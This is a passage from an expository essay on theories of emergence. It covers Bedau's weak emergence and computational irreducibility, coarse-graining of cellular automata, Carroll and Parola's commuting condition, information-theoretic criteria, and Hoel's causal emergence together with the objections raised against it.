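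Gases raise the same problem as gliders. The motion of the molecules in a room is extremely complicated, but the pressure p of an ideal gas follows from the law pV = nRT, where V is the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. Halving the volume at a fixed temperature doubles the pressure, whatever the individual molecules do. Physicists can derive this law by averaging over collisions, so the pressure isn't weakly emergent. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) uses the gas law to argue that irreducibility is never absolute and only reflects our failure to find the right variables. This is right about gases but goes too far as a general claim, because some questions about the Game of Life provably have no general method of solution, as discussed below.

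The magnet is a harder case for Bedau, because so many physicists regard it as a model of emergence. The two-dimensional version of the Ising model puts the atoms on a square grid, where each tends to match its four neighbours. The physicist Lars Onsager solved this model exactly in 1944, and C. N. Yang published a derivation of its magnetisation in 1952. For an infinite grid below the critical temperature, with no outside magnetic field, the magnetisation is

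M = (1 − 1/sinh⁴(2J/kT))^(1/8)

Here T is the temperature, J is the strength of the coupling between neighbours, k is a constant that converts temperature into energy, and sinh is the hyperbolic sine. The magnetisation M is 1 if all the atoms point the same way and 0 if half point each way. When kT is 2J, sinh(1) is about 1.175, which gives M ≈ (1 − 0.524)^(1/8) ≈ 0.91. As kT rises to about 2.27J, the sinh term falls to 1 and M falls to 0.

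By Bedau's definition, the alignment of this magnet is therefore not weakly emergent, and it wasn't before 1944 either. If the three-dimensional model had no such formula, alignment would be weakly emergent in three dimensions but not in two, although in both cases the atoms line up because they match their neighbours. One could reply that the formula gives only an average and that finding each atom's direction still requires a simulation, but then the definition counts the individual directions as emergent and not the alignment.

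### Predictable versions of unpredictable rules

In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked systematically for such shortcuts in elementary cellular automata, which consist of a single row of black and white cells. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule sets the next colour for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255.

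For each rule, they divided the row into blocks of cells and looked for a coarse-graining that gives each block a single colour, along with a new rule for the blocks. They accepted only exact matches, in which running the original rule and then coarse-graining gives the same result as coarse-graining first and then running the new rule. They succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules, including many whose behaviour looks random. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right, black and white, or both exchanged. They suspect that they could have coarse-grained these too with more computing power.

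Rule 146 shows how much grouping cells into blocks can simplify a system. Under this rule, a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours were black, or if it was white and exactly one neighbour was black. The resulting patterns look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divide the row into blocks of three and call a block black only if all three of its cells are. Three steps of rule 146 then become one step of rule 128, under which a block is black only if it and both its neighbours were black.

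Suppose 15 black cells fill exactly five blocks and everything else is white. After three steps, nine black cells in the middle still form three solid blocks, with speckles on either side. After six steps one black block is left, and after nine there are none. In general, a run of m black blocks shrinks to m − 2t blocks after 3t steps, until none are left. The formula leaves out the speckles but predicts the blocks exactly.

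Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, however. Israeli and Goldenfeld count only one elementary rule as proven irreducible, rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can. Its fully predictable version is trivial, because the sequence white-black-white-black-white can never appear in rule 110 after the start. If a block counts as black only when it contains this sequence, every block is white from then on. They found a slightly better example in a 14-colour automaton that can also carry out any computer's computations. With the unspecified parts of its rule filled in suitably, this automaton has a four-colour version that never changes but still shows three kinds of lasting structure in the original.

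An earlier letter, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, describes an automaton that runs rule 110 and rule 128 side by side without any interaction between them. The combined system is irreducible because the rule 110 half is, yet the rule 128 half is easy to predict on its own.

Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity, because physicists seldom want to know the exact state of everything. This is less of a problem for Bedau's definition than for Wolfram's, because Bedau's applies to one property at a time. The exact row that rule 146 produces may be weakly emergent even though the shrinking of its black blocks is not. But we can no longer safely infer from a system's irreducibility that its large-scale behaviour is emergent.

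### Why irreducibility is hard to prove

Weak emergence is as hard to confirm as Broad's kind, since failed attempts to find a shortcut can't prove that none exists. Bedau admits to knowing of no proof that there is no shortcut to predicting the R pentomino's fate, and says that such a proof may not exist. Bedau relies instead on empirical evidence from running such systems without finding a shortcut.

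Conway showed that patterns in the Game of Life that produce and destroy gliders can be combined into a computer able to run any program, with streams of gliders carrying the signals. Alan Turing had already proved that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. It follows, as Bedau says, that no method can tell for every starting pattern whether it will settle down. But this doesn't show that any particular pattern lacks a shortcut. The R pentomino is also an awkward example because irreducibility concerns how fast the work grows as we ask about later steps, while its settling down at step 1,103 is a single event.

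Rule 30 shows how hard these questions are even for a very simple system. If it starts from one black cell, the center column begins black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continues to look random. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about this column. One is whether any method can compute its nth cell in fewer than about n operations. Running the rule directly takes about n² cell updates. Wolfram's comparison with the digits of π shows why it is risky to guess the answer. Until the 1990s people assumed that computing the nth digit required computing all the earlier ones, but in 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to avoid this, although the work still grows at least in proportion to n.

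According to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a website about unsolved problems, all three questions were still open in October 2026, and the program Mathematica used rule 30 for many years to generate random integers. If the column has no shortcut, its cells are a good example of both weak emergence and noise.

Researchers do not agree on what a proof of irreducibility would have to show. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) says the concept lacks a robust formal definition, and builds on a strict one. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) gives a version for elementary automata: a rule is irreducible if every machine that computes the nth row, for all n, does nearly the same work as a machine that produces all the rows in turn. A theorem then guarantees that no machine can be faster than the most efficient step-by-step one.

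*Explaining Emergence* (2023) uses a strict definition of this kind and lists both rule 110 and Langton's ant as unproven. Israeli and Goldenfeld count rule 110 as proven because they use a weaker test, which requires only that some questions about the rule's long-run behaviour be undecidable. They also found that many blocks of cells cannot occur in rule 110 after its early steps. Leaving these out cuts the table for updating blocks of 21 cells to about 3% of its full size. Wolfram calls such reductions superficial, but Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that nobody has defined what separates them from real shortcuts.

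### Degrees, laws and robustness

Bedau grants that there is no sharp line and says that weak emergence comes in degrees. In the central cases, only simulation will reveal the property, and someone could actually complete the simulation. In stronger cases, the simulation would be infinite or too long to carry out. In weaker cases, a shortcut exists in principle, but people have to simulate in practice. This makes the disputes over rule 110 less worrying. But the weaker cases depend on what people can do in practice, so they make emergence depend on the observer again, a dependence that the supercalculator had removed.

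Bedau also responds to the worry that macro laws seem to provide shortcuts, since we can confidently predict that 2-2 Life will produce slime and that 3-3 Life will collapse. Bedau answers that we learned these laws by watching many runs, just as we learned that rocks break windows, whereas a derivation in the relevant sense has to follow with certainty from the micro facts. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't settle these cases. Bedau's own account depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them, and somebody might yet prove that 3-3 Life always collapses. The reply also doesn't apply to the gas law or the Ising magnet, because physicists derived those results from the micro rules.

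The most useful reply distinguishes robust weak emergence from other weak emergence. Bedau compares two patterns that each send out six evenly spaced gliders. One is a jumble of debris that does this by chance, and only the history of each cell explains it. The other is a glider gun, which sends out a glider every 46 steps. Many different arrangements of cells are glider guns, and any that fired the same gliders at the same rate would have produced the same stream. Similarly, if a transit strike puts too many cars on the road, everyone gets to work late, and they would have been late even if different cars had blocked them. Bedau argues that regularities like these show real structure at the macro level.

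Bedau gives a richer example from a model of evolution by the physicist Norman Packard. Simulated agents search a grid for resources, and their genes determine how they react to their surroundings. Bedau and a colleague, Robert Seymour, added a gene that sets each agent's own mutation rate. Over tens of thousands of steps, the rates fell to between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and the agents became better at finding resources. In another run, the researchers scrambled all the agents' behavioural genes at step 333,333. Mutation rates rose sharply while the population learned again, then fell back. Bedau takes this to support the hypothesis that evolution adjusts the rate to balance keeping old solutions against trying new ones. The rules for single agents don't include such a balance, and the researchers found the pattern only by running the model.

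Requiring robustness deals well with the complaint that weak emergence is too broad. The slime's exact arrangement isn't robust, because moving one cell at the start changes it, while the slime's spreading is robust. A flock also qualifies if its birds would have stayed together from many other starting positions. But requiring robustness strengthens the opposite complaint, that weak emergence is too narrow, because robust regularities are often the ones that can be predicted by a shortcut instead of a simulation.

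The glider gun returns to its original form after 46 steps, having released one more glider, so if nothing gets in the way, it must do the same in every later cycle. Simulating the first 46 steps is therefore enough to prove that it will have released 20 gliders after 920 steps. By the original definition, the gun's steady stream is no more weakly emergent than a glider's flight, although Bedau himself uses it as an example of robust weak emergence. The gun is a convincing case of emergence because a simple macro description predicts what it will do, which is almost the opposite of needing a simulation.

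## Is it emergent when a simpler description predicts the system?

We can predict how many gliders a glider gun will release without tracking its cells, because it releases the same number in every cycle. Under Bedau's definition, behavior that we can predict with a shortcut like this isn't emergent, but many physicists make this kind of prediction the test of emergence. On their view, a macro theory emerges from a micro theory if a many-to-one map takes micro states to macro states, and the current macro state is enough to predict later ones. *What is emergence, after all?*, which Abbas Rizi first posted in July 2025, defines emergence this way. For example, engineers can predict how a bridge will behave from its large-scale properties, without using quantum field theory.

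### The commuting condition

Carroll and Parola state the requirement exactly in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*. Let f be the coarse-graining that turns a micro state a into a macro state. The macro theory emerges if, for every micro state it covers,

f(next micro state after a) = next macro state after f(a)

In other words, we get the same result whether we run the system first or coarse-grain it first, so the two operations commute. The map f must also stay fixed over time, since otherwise we could keep adjusting it to make any macro rule hold.

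A clock with only an hour hand has twelve states, and each step moves the hand forward one hour. We can group the hours into odd and even. If the hand is at 3, it moves to 4, which is even. If we group first, 3 is odd, and the macro rule "odd becomes even" gives the same answer. This works from every starting hour, so the grouping commutes with the step.

Grouping the hours into 1 to 6 and 7 to 12 does not commute with the hand's movement. A hand at 3 moves to 4 and stays in its group, but a hand at 6 moves to 7 and leaves it. Since 3 and 6 belong to the same macro state, a macro rule would have to give that state two successors.

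In general, a grouping commutes only if any two states in the same group always move to the same group. This condition is demanding even for a clock. Of the 4,213,597 ways to group twelve hours, only six commute. These group together hours that are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12 apart. Grouping hours that are 1 apart puts all the hours in one group, while grouping hours that are 12 apart keeps every hour separate. Carroll and Parola point out that throwing away information about a system usually makes accurate prediction impossible.

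### Five types of emergence

Carroll and Parola sort emergence into types according to how the macro states depend on the micro states:

| Type | Relation between the levels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Featureless | The map commutes, but the micro theory need not divide the system into parts | Newton's mechanics from quantum mechanics |
| Local and direct | Each macro part depends on a particular collection of micro parts, by a short formula | The density and pressure of a fluid |
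| Local and incompressible | The same, but the map is hardly shorter than a list of cases | A glider |
| Nonlocal | Macro properties depend on scattered micro parts, or interact in ways that look nonlocal from below | A treaty between countries |
| Augmented | The macro theory includes things that the micro state does not determine | Consciousness, on views like Chalmers's |

In the first type, quantum particles can be entangled, in which case no particle has a complete state of its own. But if each particle's wave function is nearly separate from the others and concentrated in a small region, the particle's average position and momentum approximately obey Newton's laws. Many wave functions have the same averages, so using these averages to describe the system is a coarse-graining, even though it doesn't start from parts.

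Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, is a less exotic example of the nonlocal type. Passengers feel it when a lift starts to move. Newton's laws give a passenger's acceleration from the forces acting at that moment. To find the jerk, we also need to know how those forces are changing, which depends on the rest of the lift.

The augmented type doesn't meet the commuting condition because a single micro state can correspond to several macro states, so no map leads from micro states to macro states. Carroll and Parola include this type to allow for strong emergence, but they see no reason in known physics to expect it. They don't claim that any one type is the correct meaning of "emergence".

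### Macro descriptions with a memory

Dividing the clock face into halves isn't useless for prediction. Anyone who has seen the hand cross from one half to the other knows that it will cross again six hours later. Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, allow for this by letting predictions use the past of the macro description as well as its present. They call a macro variable Y dynamically independent of the micro variable X if knowing X's past doesn't improve on the prediction of Y from its own past. They measure any improvement, in bits, by the transfer entropy:

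T = H(next Y, given Y's past) − H(next Y, given the pasts of both Y and X)

Here H is the uncertainty that remains about the next value of Y. For odd and even hours, T is zero because one reading is enough to predict the next. For the two halves, suppose all hours are equally likely and we have a single reading. The hand then has a 1 in 6 chance of crossing during the next hour, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the exact hour would remove it, so T is 0.65 bits. But after six hourly readings, either we have seen the hand cross or it is just about to, so T falls to zero.

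The halves therefore fail the commuting condition but pass Barnett and Seth's test once the record is long enough. Carroll and Parola would include memory in the present state. For the clock, that state would record the half and the number of hours since the last crossing, which together identify the exact hour. The macro description can then predict its own future, but only because it has regained all the detail it was meant to leave out.

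When a description needs the past to make predictions, adding a variable can often remove that need. The magnetisation of a piece of iron depends on the magnetic fields applied to it earlier as well as the present one. But Shalizi and Moore explain in *What Is a Macrostate?* that the present field and the present magnetisation together are enough to predict how the iron will respond. They think good macro descriptions generally arise this way, with scientists starting from what they can observe and adding variables until the past no longer helps with prediction.

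### Predictive efficiency

Shalizi and Moore don't count every self-predicting macro description as emergent. It must also be more efficient to predict than the micro description. To define efficiency, they group together all the histories that lead to the same predictions about the future, and call each group a causal state. The efficiency of a description is then

E / C

where E is the mutual information between its past and its future, and C is the entropy of its causal states. C is the amount of information needed for the best possible prediction, and E is how much that prediction reveals. E is never larger than C, so the efficiency is at most 1. If the present state is all that matters for prediction, and each state predicts something different, then E = C − h, where h is the uncertainty about the next state.

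Their example is a cubic centimetre of argon at a fixed temperature and pressure, with a fixed number of atoms. Its internal energy still fluctuates slightly. They calculate that specifying the energy takes 33.3 bits, and that the uncertainty about its value a millisecond later is 4.4 bits. E is therefore 33.3 − 4.4 = 28.9 bits, and the efficiency is 28.9/33.3 ≈ 0.87. Specifying the state of all the atoms takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, half of which are uncertain a nanosecond later, so the efficiency is 0.5. The energy is a coarse-graining of the atoms' states and is more efficient to predict, so it emerges from them. The comparison favours the atoms because their prediction covers a much shorter time, and over a millisecond their efficiency would be close to zero.

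Coarse-graining can also lower efficiency, which James Crutchfield has called "submergence". According to *Properties of Persistent Mutual Information and Emergence* (2012), Shalizi also calls a process "intrinsically emergent" if some other process emerges from it. This is an odd use of the word, since the motion of the atoms would count as intrinsically emergent because the energy emerges from it.

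The formula gives a sensible result for the clock. Specifying one of twelve hours takes 3.58 bits, all of which help to predict the future, so the efficiency is 1. Specifying only whether the hour is odd or even takes 1 bit, and the efficiency is also 1. Grouping the hours in this way doesn't increase the efficiency, so it isn't emergent.

The same reasoning excludes gliders. The Game of Life is deterministic, so a complete description of a finite grid leaves no uncertainty about the next step. Its efficiency, E/C, is already 1, and no macro description can do better. Yet Shalizi and Moore use cellular automata to show the benefits of coarse-graining, and write that the full micro state is too detailed to be of use because C is much too high. Describing the grid in terms of gliders does reduce C, but it doesn't raise E/C if E falls by the same proportion.

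### Parity, weight and noise

Without the efficiency requirement, the criterion is too broad. Odd and even hours pass because they always alternate, but few people would say that evenness emerges from a clock. The criterion does exclude the sorted deck, at least under perfect shuffles, because "out of order" has no single successor. A deck that is out of order usually stays that way after the next shuffle, but after the seventh of the eight shuffles, the next one restores the order.

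Putting every state into a single group also passes, for any system. The macro rule is then that the one state is followed by itself, which is always true. Israeli and Goldenfeld's predictable version of rule 110, in which every block is white forever, is an example. Shalizi and Moore mention the same trick and dismiss it because it captures nothing important about the system.

Noise can also pass this test. Barnett and Seth describe a system of two variables, the second of which takes a fresh random value at each step. Nothing helps predict it, including its own past, so T is zero and it counts as dynamically independent. They see this as an advantage, because finding pure noise in a system tells us something about the system and lets us set the noise aside. That makes a tool for finding such variables useful, but it is a poor reason to call them emergent.

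The weight of a heap is the most awkward case. If nobody adds or removes a stone, the heap will weigh the same tomorrow, and knowing where each stone lies wouldn't improve the prediction. Barnett and Seth give the similar example of a galaxy, whose total momentum predicts itself perfectly, whatever the individual stars do, because momentum is conserved. They acknowledge that conserved quantities predict themselves trivially.

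They also report preliminary results suggesting that this case is not isolated. In systems that change smoothly and deterministically, as in classical mechanics, the variables that pass exactly are all built from conserved quantities and one variable that behaves like time. Wimsatt's tests counted nearly everything except conserved quantities as emergent, so the two criteria give nearly opposite results in classical mechanics.

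### Software as the model case

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, remove some of these cases by asking what a macro description computes. They model emergence on a running program. When a computer executes c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, not on the details of the electrons in the computer's transistors. They call a macro level causally closed if all the differences that matter to its future are visible at that level. They prove that a macro level is causally closed if and only if its past predicts its future as well as the micro past does.

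Rosas and colleagues then compare the causal states of the two levels and the transitions between them. Noise and a description that puts everything into one group each have only one causal state, because every history leads to the same predictions, so they call both computationally trivial. They also count two copies of the same process as one computation, since otherwise they would count too many emergent levels.

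This is an improvement, but it doesn't rule out the division into odd and even hours. The full clock has twelve causal states. The two halves of the clock face also have twelve, because a long enough record reveals the exact hour. They therefore carry out the same computation as the full clock. Odd and even hours have two causal states, so their computation is non-trivial and differs from the micro-level one. This puts them in the most favourable of the four classes that Rosas and colleagues distinguish. The weight of a heap is also non-trivial if it varies from heap to heap, since each possible weight is then a separate causal state.

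Any well-engineered digital machine also meets the criterion. An XOR gate treats every voltage within a certain range as a 1, so its output depends on the logical values of its inputs and not on the exact voltages. Engineers choose these ranges so that the macro rule holds. The COBOL program meets the criterion for the same reason. In *Emergence Explained*, Abbott points out that engineers specify a system in terms that don't depend on how it is built, and he counts what most running software does as emergent.

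Rosas and colleagues would not regard this as a mistake, since they got the idea from software. They can also say that computers show more clearly than any flock what it means for a level to follow its own rules. But a criterion based only on prediction can't address Chalmers's worry that the programmer put all the complexity in by hand, because meeting the criterion doesn't depend on where the macro rules came from.

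### Laws that almost hold

The criterion is also too narrow if it requires an exact macro law, because the Ising model has none for its magnetisation alone. Suppose a large, cold grid has 100 atoms pointing up and the rest pointing down. If the 100 atoms form a solid block, most of them match their neighbours and tend to stay as they are. If they are scattered, each has only neighbours that point down, and most will soon flip. The magnetisation is the same in both cases, so it can't fully determine what happens next.

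A flock probably has the same problem, because its next turn depends on which birds are near one another, not just on their average heading. Barnett and Seth open with starlings as an example of emergence, but they accept that many complex systems have no exactly independent macro variable. In the linear systems they study, if the next state depends on more than one earlier step, such variables exist only for special coefficient values.

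Rizi's own example of herd immunity is similar. One person with measles infects about 15 others in a population with no immunity. If everyone mixed evenly, an outbreak would die out once more than 14/15 of the population (about 93%) were immune, because each case would then infect fewer than one other person. In a real social network, it also matters who is immune. *What is emergence, after all?* describes each immune person as a firewall, which is larger if the person has more contacts. Two towns with the same proportion of immune people can therefore have very different outbreaks, so the proportion alone doesn't predict the outcome.

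The obvious solution is to accept approximate laws, as Carroll and Parola do. They also let a macro theory apply to only some micro states. Barnett and Seth search for the macro variables that come closest to independence at each scale. In a model with nine variables, they found one exactly independent combination with two dimensions and another with six. No five-dimensional combination was exactly independent, but one came close.

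But an approximate law needs a tolerance, and somebody has to choose it. If we always predict that the clock's hand will stay in the same half for the next hour, we will be right ten times out of twelve. If we tolerate errors up to 20% of the time, the halves of the clock face become emergent after all.

The same problem arises with temperature in a real system. According to *What is emergence, after all?*, the temperature of N particles is precise only to within a fraction of about 1/√N, which is 10% for 100 particles and 1% for 10,000. The fraction is tiny for any gas we could see or feel, so the choice of tolerance makes no practical difference there. But nothing in the gas determines how many particles are needed for temperature to emerge.

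### Useful to whom?

Requiring a macro description to compress the micro description substantially does not exclude every trivial case. It rules out keeping every hour separate, but grouping the hours into odd and even reduces 3.58 bits to 1, and the groups still predict themselves perfectly, so they count as an excellent macro description by this standard. A single group that contains every hour compresses even more.

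Requiring the macro past to reduce uncertainty about the macro future works better. According to Barnett and Seth, an earlier measure of Seth's already included a requirement of this kind. The single group fails because there is no uncertainty to reduce, and noise fails because its past doesn't help predict its future. But odd and even hours still pass, because knowing whether the current hour is odd or even gives a full bit of information about the next hour.

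If a description must be useful to count as emergent, then whether evenness counts depends on who is using the clock. Someone who takes medicine every two hours might find it very useful to know whether the hour is odd or even, so evenness would be emergent for this person but not for someone who has no use for it. *What is emergence, after all?* calls such maps "purpose-driven" and says that no universal recipe picks out the right macro variables.

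Rosas and colleagues suggest a less personal kind of usefulness, which is how easily someone can control a system at a given level. It is almost impossible to change the momentum of one chosen molecule in a glass of water, but easy to warm the whole glass. They say that a system behaves as if it were running software to the extent that it is controllable at some scale "at a reasonable thermodynamic cost". Thermodynamic cost is a physical quantity, but how much is reasonable depends on who is controlling the system. The test also does not exclude the heap, since we can change its weight by adding a stone.

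These choices make emergence depend on the observer again, but less than defining it by surprise does. Shalizi and Moore say that "Nature has no preferred questions": we choose which variables to observe and predict, and the system's dynamics then determine which macro states predict them best. An engineer who cares about currents in a tank of water needs the density at each point, while someone who cares only about the whole tank can use averages, and each can be right about their own question.

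Barnett and Seth similarly associate emergence with particular "ways of looking" at a system, although whether a given macro variable is independent doesn't depend on who is looking. This is reasonable, since a map can be accurate for everyone even if only some people need it. But it leaves open whether usefulness is part of the definition. If it is, whether a clock's evenness is emergent can depend on a medical prescription. If usefulness is only a reason to study some emergent properties and ignore others, then the evenness of the hours and the weight of the heap are emergent but uninteresting.

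## Is it emergent when the whole is a stronger cause than the parts?

A macro description can predict a system's future macro states and still add nothing to the micro description. If you know that a clock's hour is odd, you can predict that the next will be even, but anyone who can read the hour already knows that it is odd. In 2013 the neuroscientists Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed a stricter test, which they called causal emergence. A system passes if its macro states determine what happens next more strongly than its micro states do. In *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), Hoel presents the theory as a way to find a causal role for wholes, which Kim's exclusion argument seemed to deny them.

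Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, count this as one of two prominent quantitative theories of emergence from the past decade. In the other, Rosas and colleagues use the name "causal emergence" for a measure of information that the parts carry jointly.

### Effective information

Hoel and his colleagues measure causal strength by effective information. This is the information, in bits, that a system's present state gives about its next state when an experimenter puts the system in each possible state equally often.

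The experimenter has to set the states because observation can hide a cause. Suppose a light switch completely controls a bulb, but people leave it on 99% of the time. Observing the switch then gives only 0.08 bits of information about the bulb. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, argue that a switch's causal power shouldn't depend on how often people use it. If someone sets the switch to on and off equally often, the effective information is 1 bit. If the bulb fails to light 20% of the time when the switch is on, the effective information falls to 0.61 bits.

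For a system with n states, each set with probability 1/n, the formula is

EI = H(next) − H(next | present)

H(next) is the uncertainty about the next state, and H(next | present) is the uncertainty that remains when we know the present one. Effective information can also be split into two components:

determinism = 1 − H(next | present) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(next) / log₂ n

EI = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy)

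Determinism falls with noise, from 1 if every state has only one possible successor to 0 if every state is equally likely to lead to any state. Degeneracy rises when different states converge on the same successors, from 0 if every state is equally likely to come next to 1 if all states lead to the same one.

A macro description has fewer states than the micro description, so log₂ n is smaller. The macro description can still have more effective information if grouping the states removes enough noise or convergence.

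### A shuffle that counts as emergent

Suppose a system has four states. From state 0, 1 or 2, it moves to 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. If it is in state 3, it stays there.

If we set each state a quarter of the time, all four are equally likely to come next, so H(next) is 2 bits. Knowing the present state leaves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty three quarters of the time and none otherwise, so H(next | present) is about 1.19 bits. The effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

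We can group states 0, 1 and 2 into macro state A and treat state 3 as macro state B. Each macro state always leads to itself. If we set each one half the time, the effective information is 1 bit. This is higher than the micro value, so the system is causally emergent.

| System | log₂ n | Determinism | Degeneracy | Effective information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four states, each with its own unique successor | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 bits |
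| Four states that all lead to the same one | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Four states that each lead anywhere at random | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| The shuffle, micro description | 2 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.81 bits |
| The shuffle, macro description | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |

Few people would call this system emergent, since it either moves at random among three states or stays in the fourth. Yet adding more random states makes it more emergent by this measure. Hoel shows that if the system moves at random among all but one of its n states, the macro value stays at 1 bit while the micro value falls towards zero as n grows. With 1,000 states, the micro value is about 0.01 bits.

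The weight of a heap can be causally emergent in the same way. Suppose a platform holds either a small heap of stones, which can lie in three arrangements, or a single boulder, which can lie in only one. Every minute, someone rearranges the heap at random. If the heap's arrangements are states 0, 1 and 2 and the boulder is state 3, this is the same system as before, and A and B are the two weights. So weight, the standard example of a resultant property, is causally emergent here as long as the random rearranging continues.

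Hoel defends the idea by comparing a system to a noisy communication channel. One person could send twelve binary digits by choosing the system's present state while another reads the next state. Using a different micro state for each possible pair of digits takes six steps but produces many errors, while using only A and B takes twelve steps and produces none. Hoel regards a macro description as an error-correcting code, like those Claude Shannon showed can make communication over noisy channels reliable.

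The advantage is real, but it doesn't require macro states. A sender who uses only states 0 and 3 can also send one reliable bit per step if the receiver treats 0, 1 and 2 as the same signal.

Hoel also counts leaving states out as a macro description, which makes the criterion even broader. In one example, six of eight states jump to any state at random and the other two stay where they are. The effective information is 0.63 bits for all eight states but 1 bit for the two stable ones alone, so the system counts as emergent when the description leaves out the other six.

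The criterion correctly excludes some cases. Pure noise has zero effective information however we group its states. A clock's exact hour has more effective information than whether the hour is odd or even, so evenness doesn't emerge from the clock. Grouping the orders of a deck under perfect shuffles also lowers effective information, because each order has exactly one successor and one predecessor.

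### A gas that cannot qualify

The clock and the deck fail because their micro descriptions already have the maximum effective information. For a system with n states, effective information cannot exceed log₂ n, and it reaches that limit only if every state has a unique successor. Such a system is deterministic and reversible, so its present state determines both its future and its past. A grouping has fewer states, so its effective information must be lower.

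Newton's laws are also deterministic and reversible. If we idealise a gas as a finite set of states that follow such laws exactly, no grouping of those states can be causally emergent. The criterion therefore excludes temperature and every other macro property of the gas.

Whether the four-state system counts as emergent depends on noise that its macro description leaves out. If the first three states follow a fixed cycle, from 0 to 1 to 2 and back to 0, instead of shuffling randomly, A still always leads to A and B to B, so the macro description is the same. But the micro value is now 2 bits, so the system is no longer emergent.

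But randomness isn't essential, because degeneracy can have the same effect. Hoel gives the example of six connected AND gates, each of which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The network is deterministic, but many of its states lead to the same next state, so its degeneracy is 0.59 and its effective information is only 2.43 bits. The best grouping has eight states, no degeneracy and 3 bits of effective information. The Game of Life is also deterministic but not reversible, since a lone live cell and an empty grid both lead to an empty grid, so its determinism doesn't automatically exclude gliders.

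Hoel considers it an open question whether the micro level of physics is perfectly deterministic and reversible. Even if it is, he argues, the theory can help scientists choose a level of description when the micro level is unknown or their measurements are noisy. That is a good reason to use the method, but it means that whether a system counts as emergent depends on how much noise is in a scientist's model.

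### Setting every state equally often

The best-known objection to the comparison comes from the computer scientist Aaronson, who calls the result a "normalization issue" in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*. In his example, states 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 leads to itself. The micro value is 0.54 bits. Grouping the first seven states raises the value to 1 bit, but only because the experimenter now sets state 8 half the time instead of an eighth of the time.

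Aaronson would require the two descriptions to use matching probabilities. If each micro state has a probability of 1/8, the group of seven should have 7/8. The macro value is then 0.54 bits, the same as the micro value. Whenever the probabilities match, knowing the macro state can't give us more information about the future than knowing the exact micro state, because we can work out the macro state from the micro state.

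The same correction removes the whole gain in the four-state system. If A has a probability of ¾ and B has ¼, the macro value is 0.81 bits, the same as the micro value. We can also match the probabilities the other way, by setting state 3 half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. The micro value is then 1 bit, equal to the macro value.

Grouping states into equal-sized groups can therefore never raise effective information. Setting the micro states equally often also sets the groups equally often, so the probabilities already match. The shuffle counts as emergent because one group has three states and the other has one.

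Hoel replies to Aaronson in The Intrinsic Perspective's *a primer on causal emergence*. He argues that to match the probabilities, we would have to count the atomic arrangements behind "up" and "down" before measuring how strongly a light switch affects a bulb. The strength of the connection would depend on details that have nothing to do with switches. Matching them the other way would mean treating the micro level as if it were a macro level.

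This is a good argument about how to test a light switch, which people can flip without tracking its atoms, but it is less convincing as a way to compare two levels. In the four-state system, an experimenter who sets exact micro states can get the full bit by setting state 3 more often. The extra information comes from choosing the settings well, which doesn't require the macro description.

Comolatti and Hoel admit that treating all possibilities equally can also give absurd results. Suppose you ask a friend to water your plant while you are away, the friend forgets, and the plant dies. It would have lived if either the friend or the Queen of England had watered it. If both possibilities count equally, the Queen is as much to blame as the friend. Comolatti and Hoel reply that the problem is smaller when a model already contains only relevant possibilities, such as the states of a set of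 logic gates.

### What does it mean to set a macro state?

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, argue that the theory makes interventions on macro states ambiguous. To set the four-state system to A, an experimenter has to put it in state 0, 1 or 2, and Hoel's formula averages over the three. The averaging causes no problem here because all three states behave alike, but the theory can also group states that behave differently.

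For example, suppose a system has three states:

- State 0 moves to 0 or 1 with equal probability.
- State 1 moves to 0 or 1 with a probability of 40% each, and to 2 with a probability of 20%.
- State 2 stays where it is.

The effective information is 0.73 bits for the three states and 0.76 bits if we group states 0 and 1, so the grouping is causally emergent. But "set the system to the first group" is ambiguous, because the chance of moving to state 2 at the next step is zero if the experimenter chooses state 0 and 20% if they choose state 1. The grouping also fails the commuting condition, because no single macro rule is correct for both states.

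According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, the problem arises because the original theory chooses the grouping with the most effective information and ignores any mismatch between the macro rule and the micro rule.

Eberhardt and Lee also object that, in Hoel's account, the result can depend on whether a scientist ignores some variables before or after grouping states. They think any account of causes at several levels should avoid this.

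Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, argues that even if effective information is higher at the macro level, this shows only that the macro description gives a better causal explanation, not that the whole has new causal powers. Anyone who sets a macro state must also set a micro state, so the macro cause never acts without a micro cause. Dewhurst accepts that effective information can identify real patterns, which support predictions more efficiently than a full list of micro states.

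Dewhurst is right that Hoel's theory doesn't establish the kind of new powers that Broad or Wilson's strong emergentists had in mind. Hoel accepts that the micro description fixes every macro description and says his theory is compatible with physicalism. They still disagree about whether a more informative causal description means that the whole is a stronger cause than its parts.

### A dozen other measures

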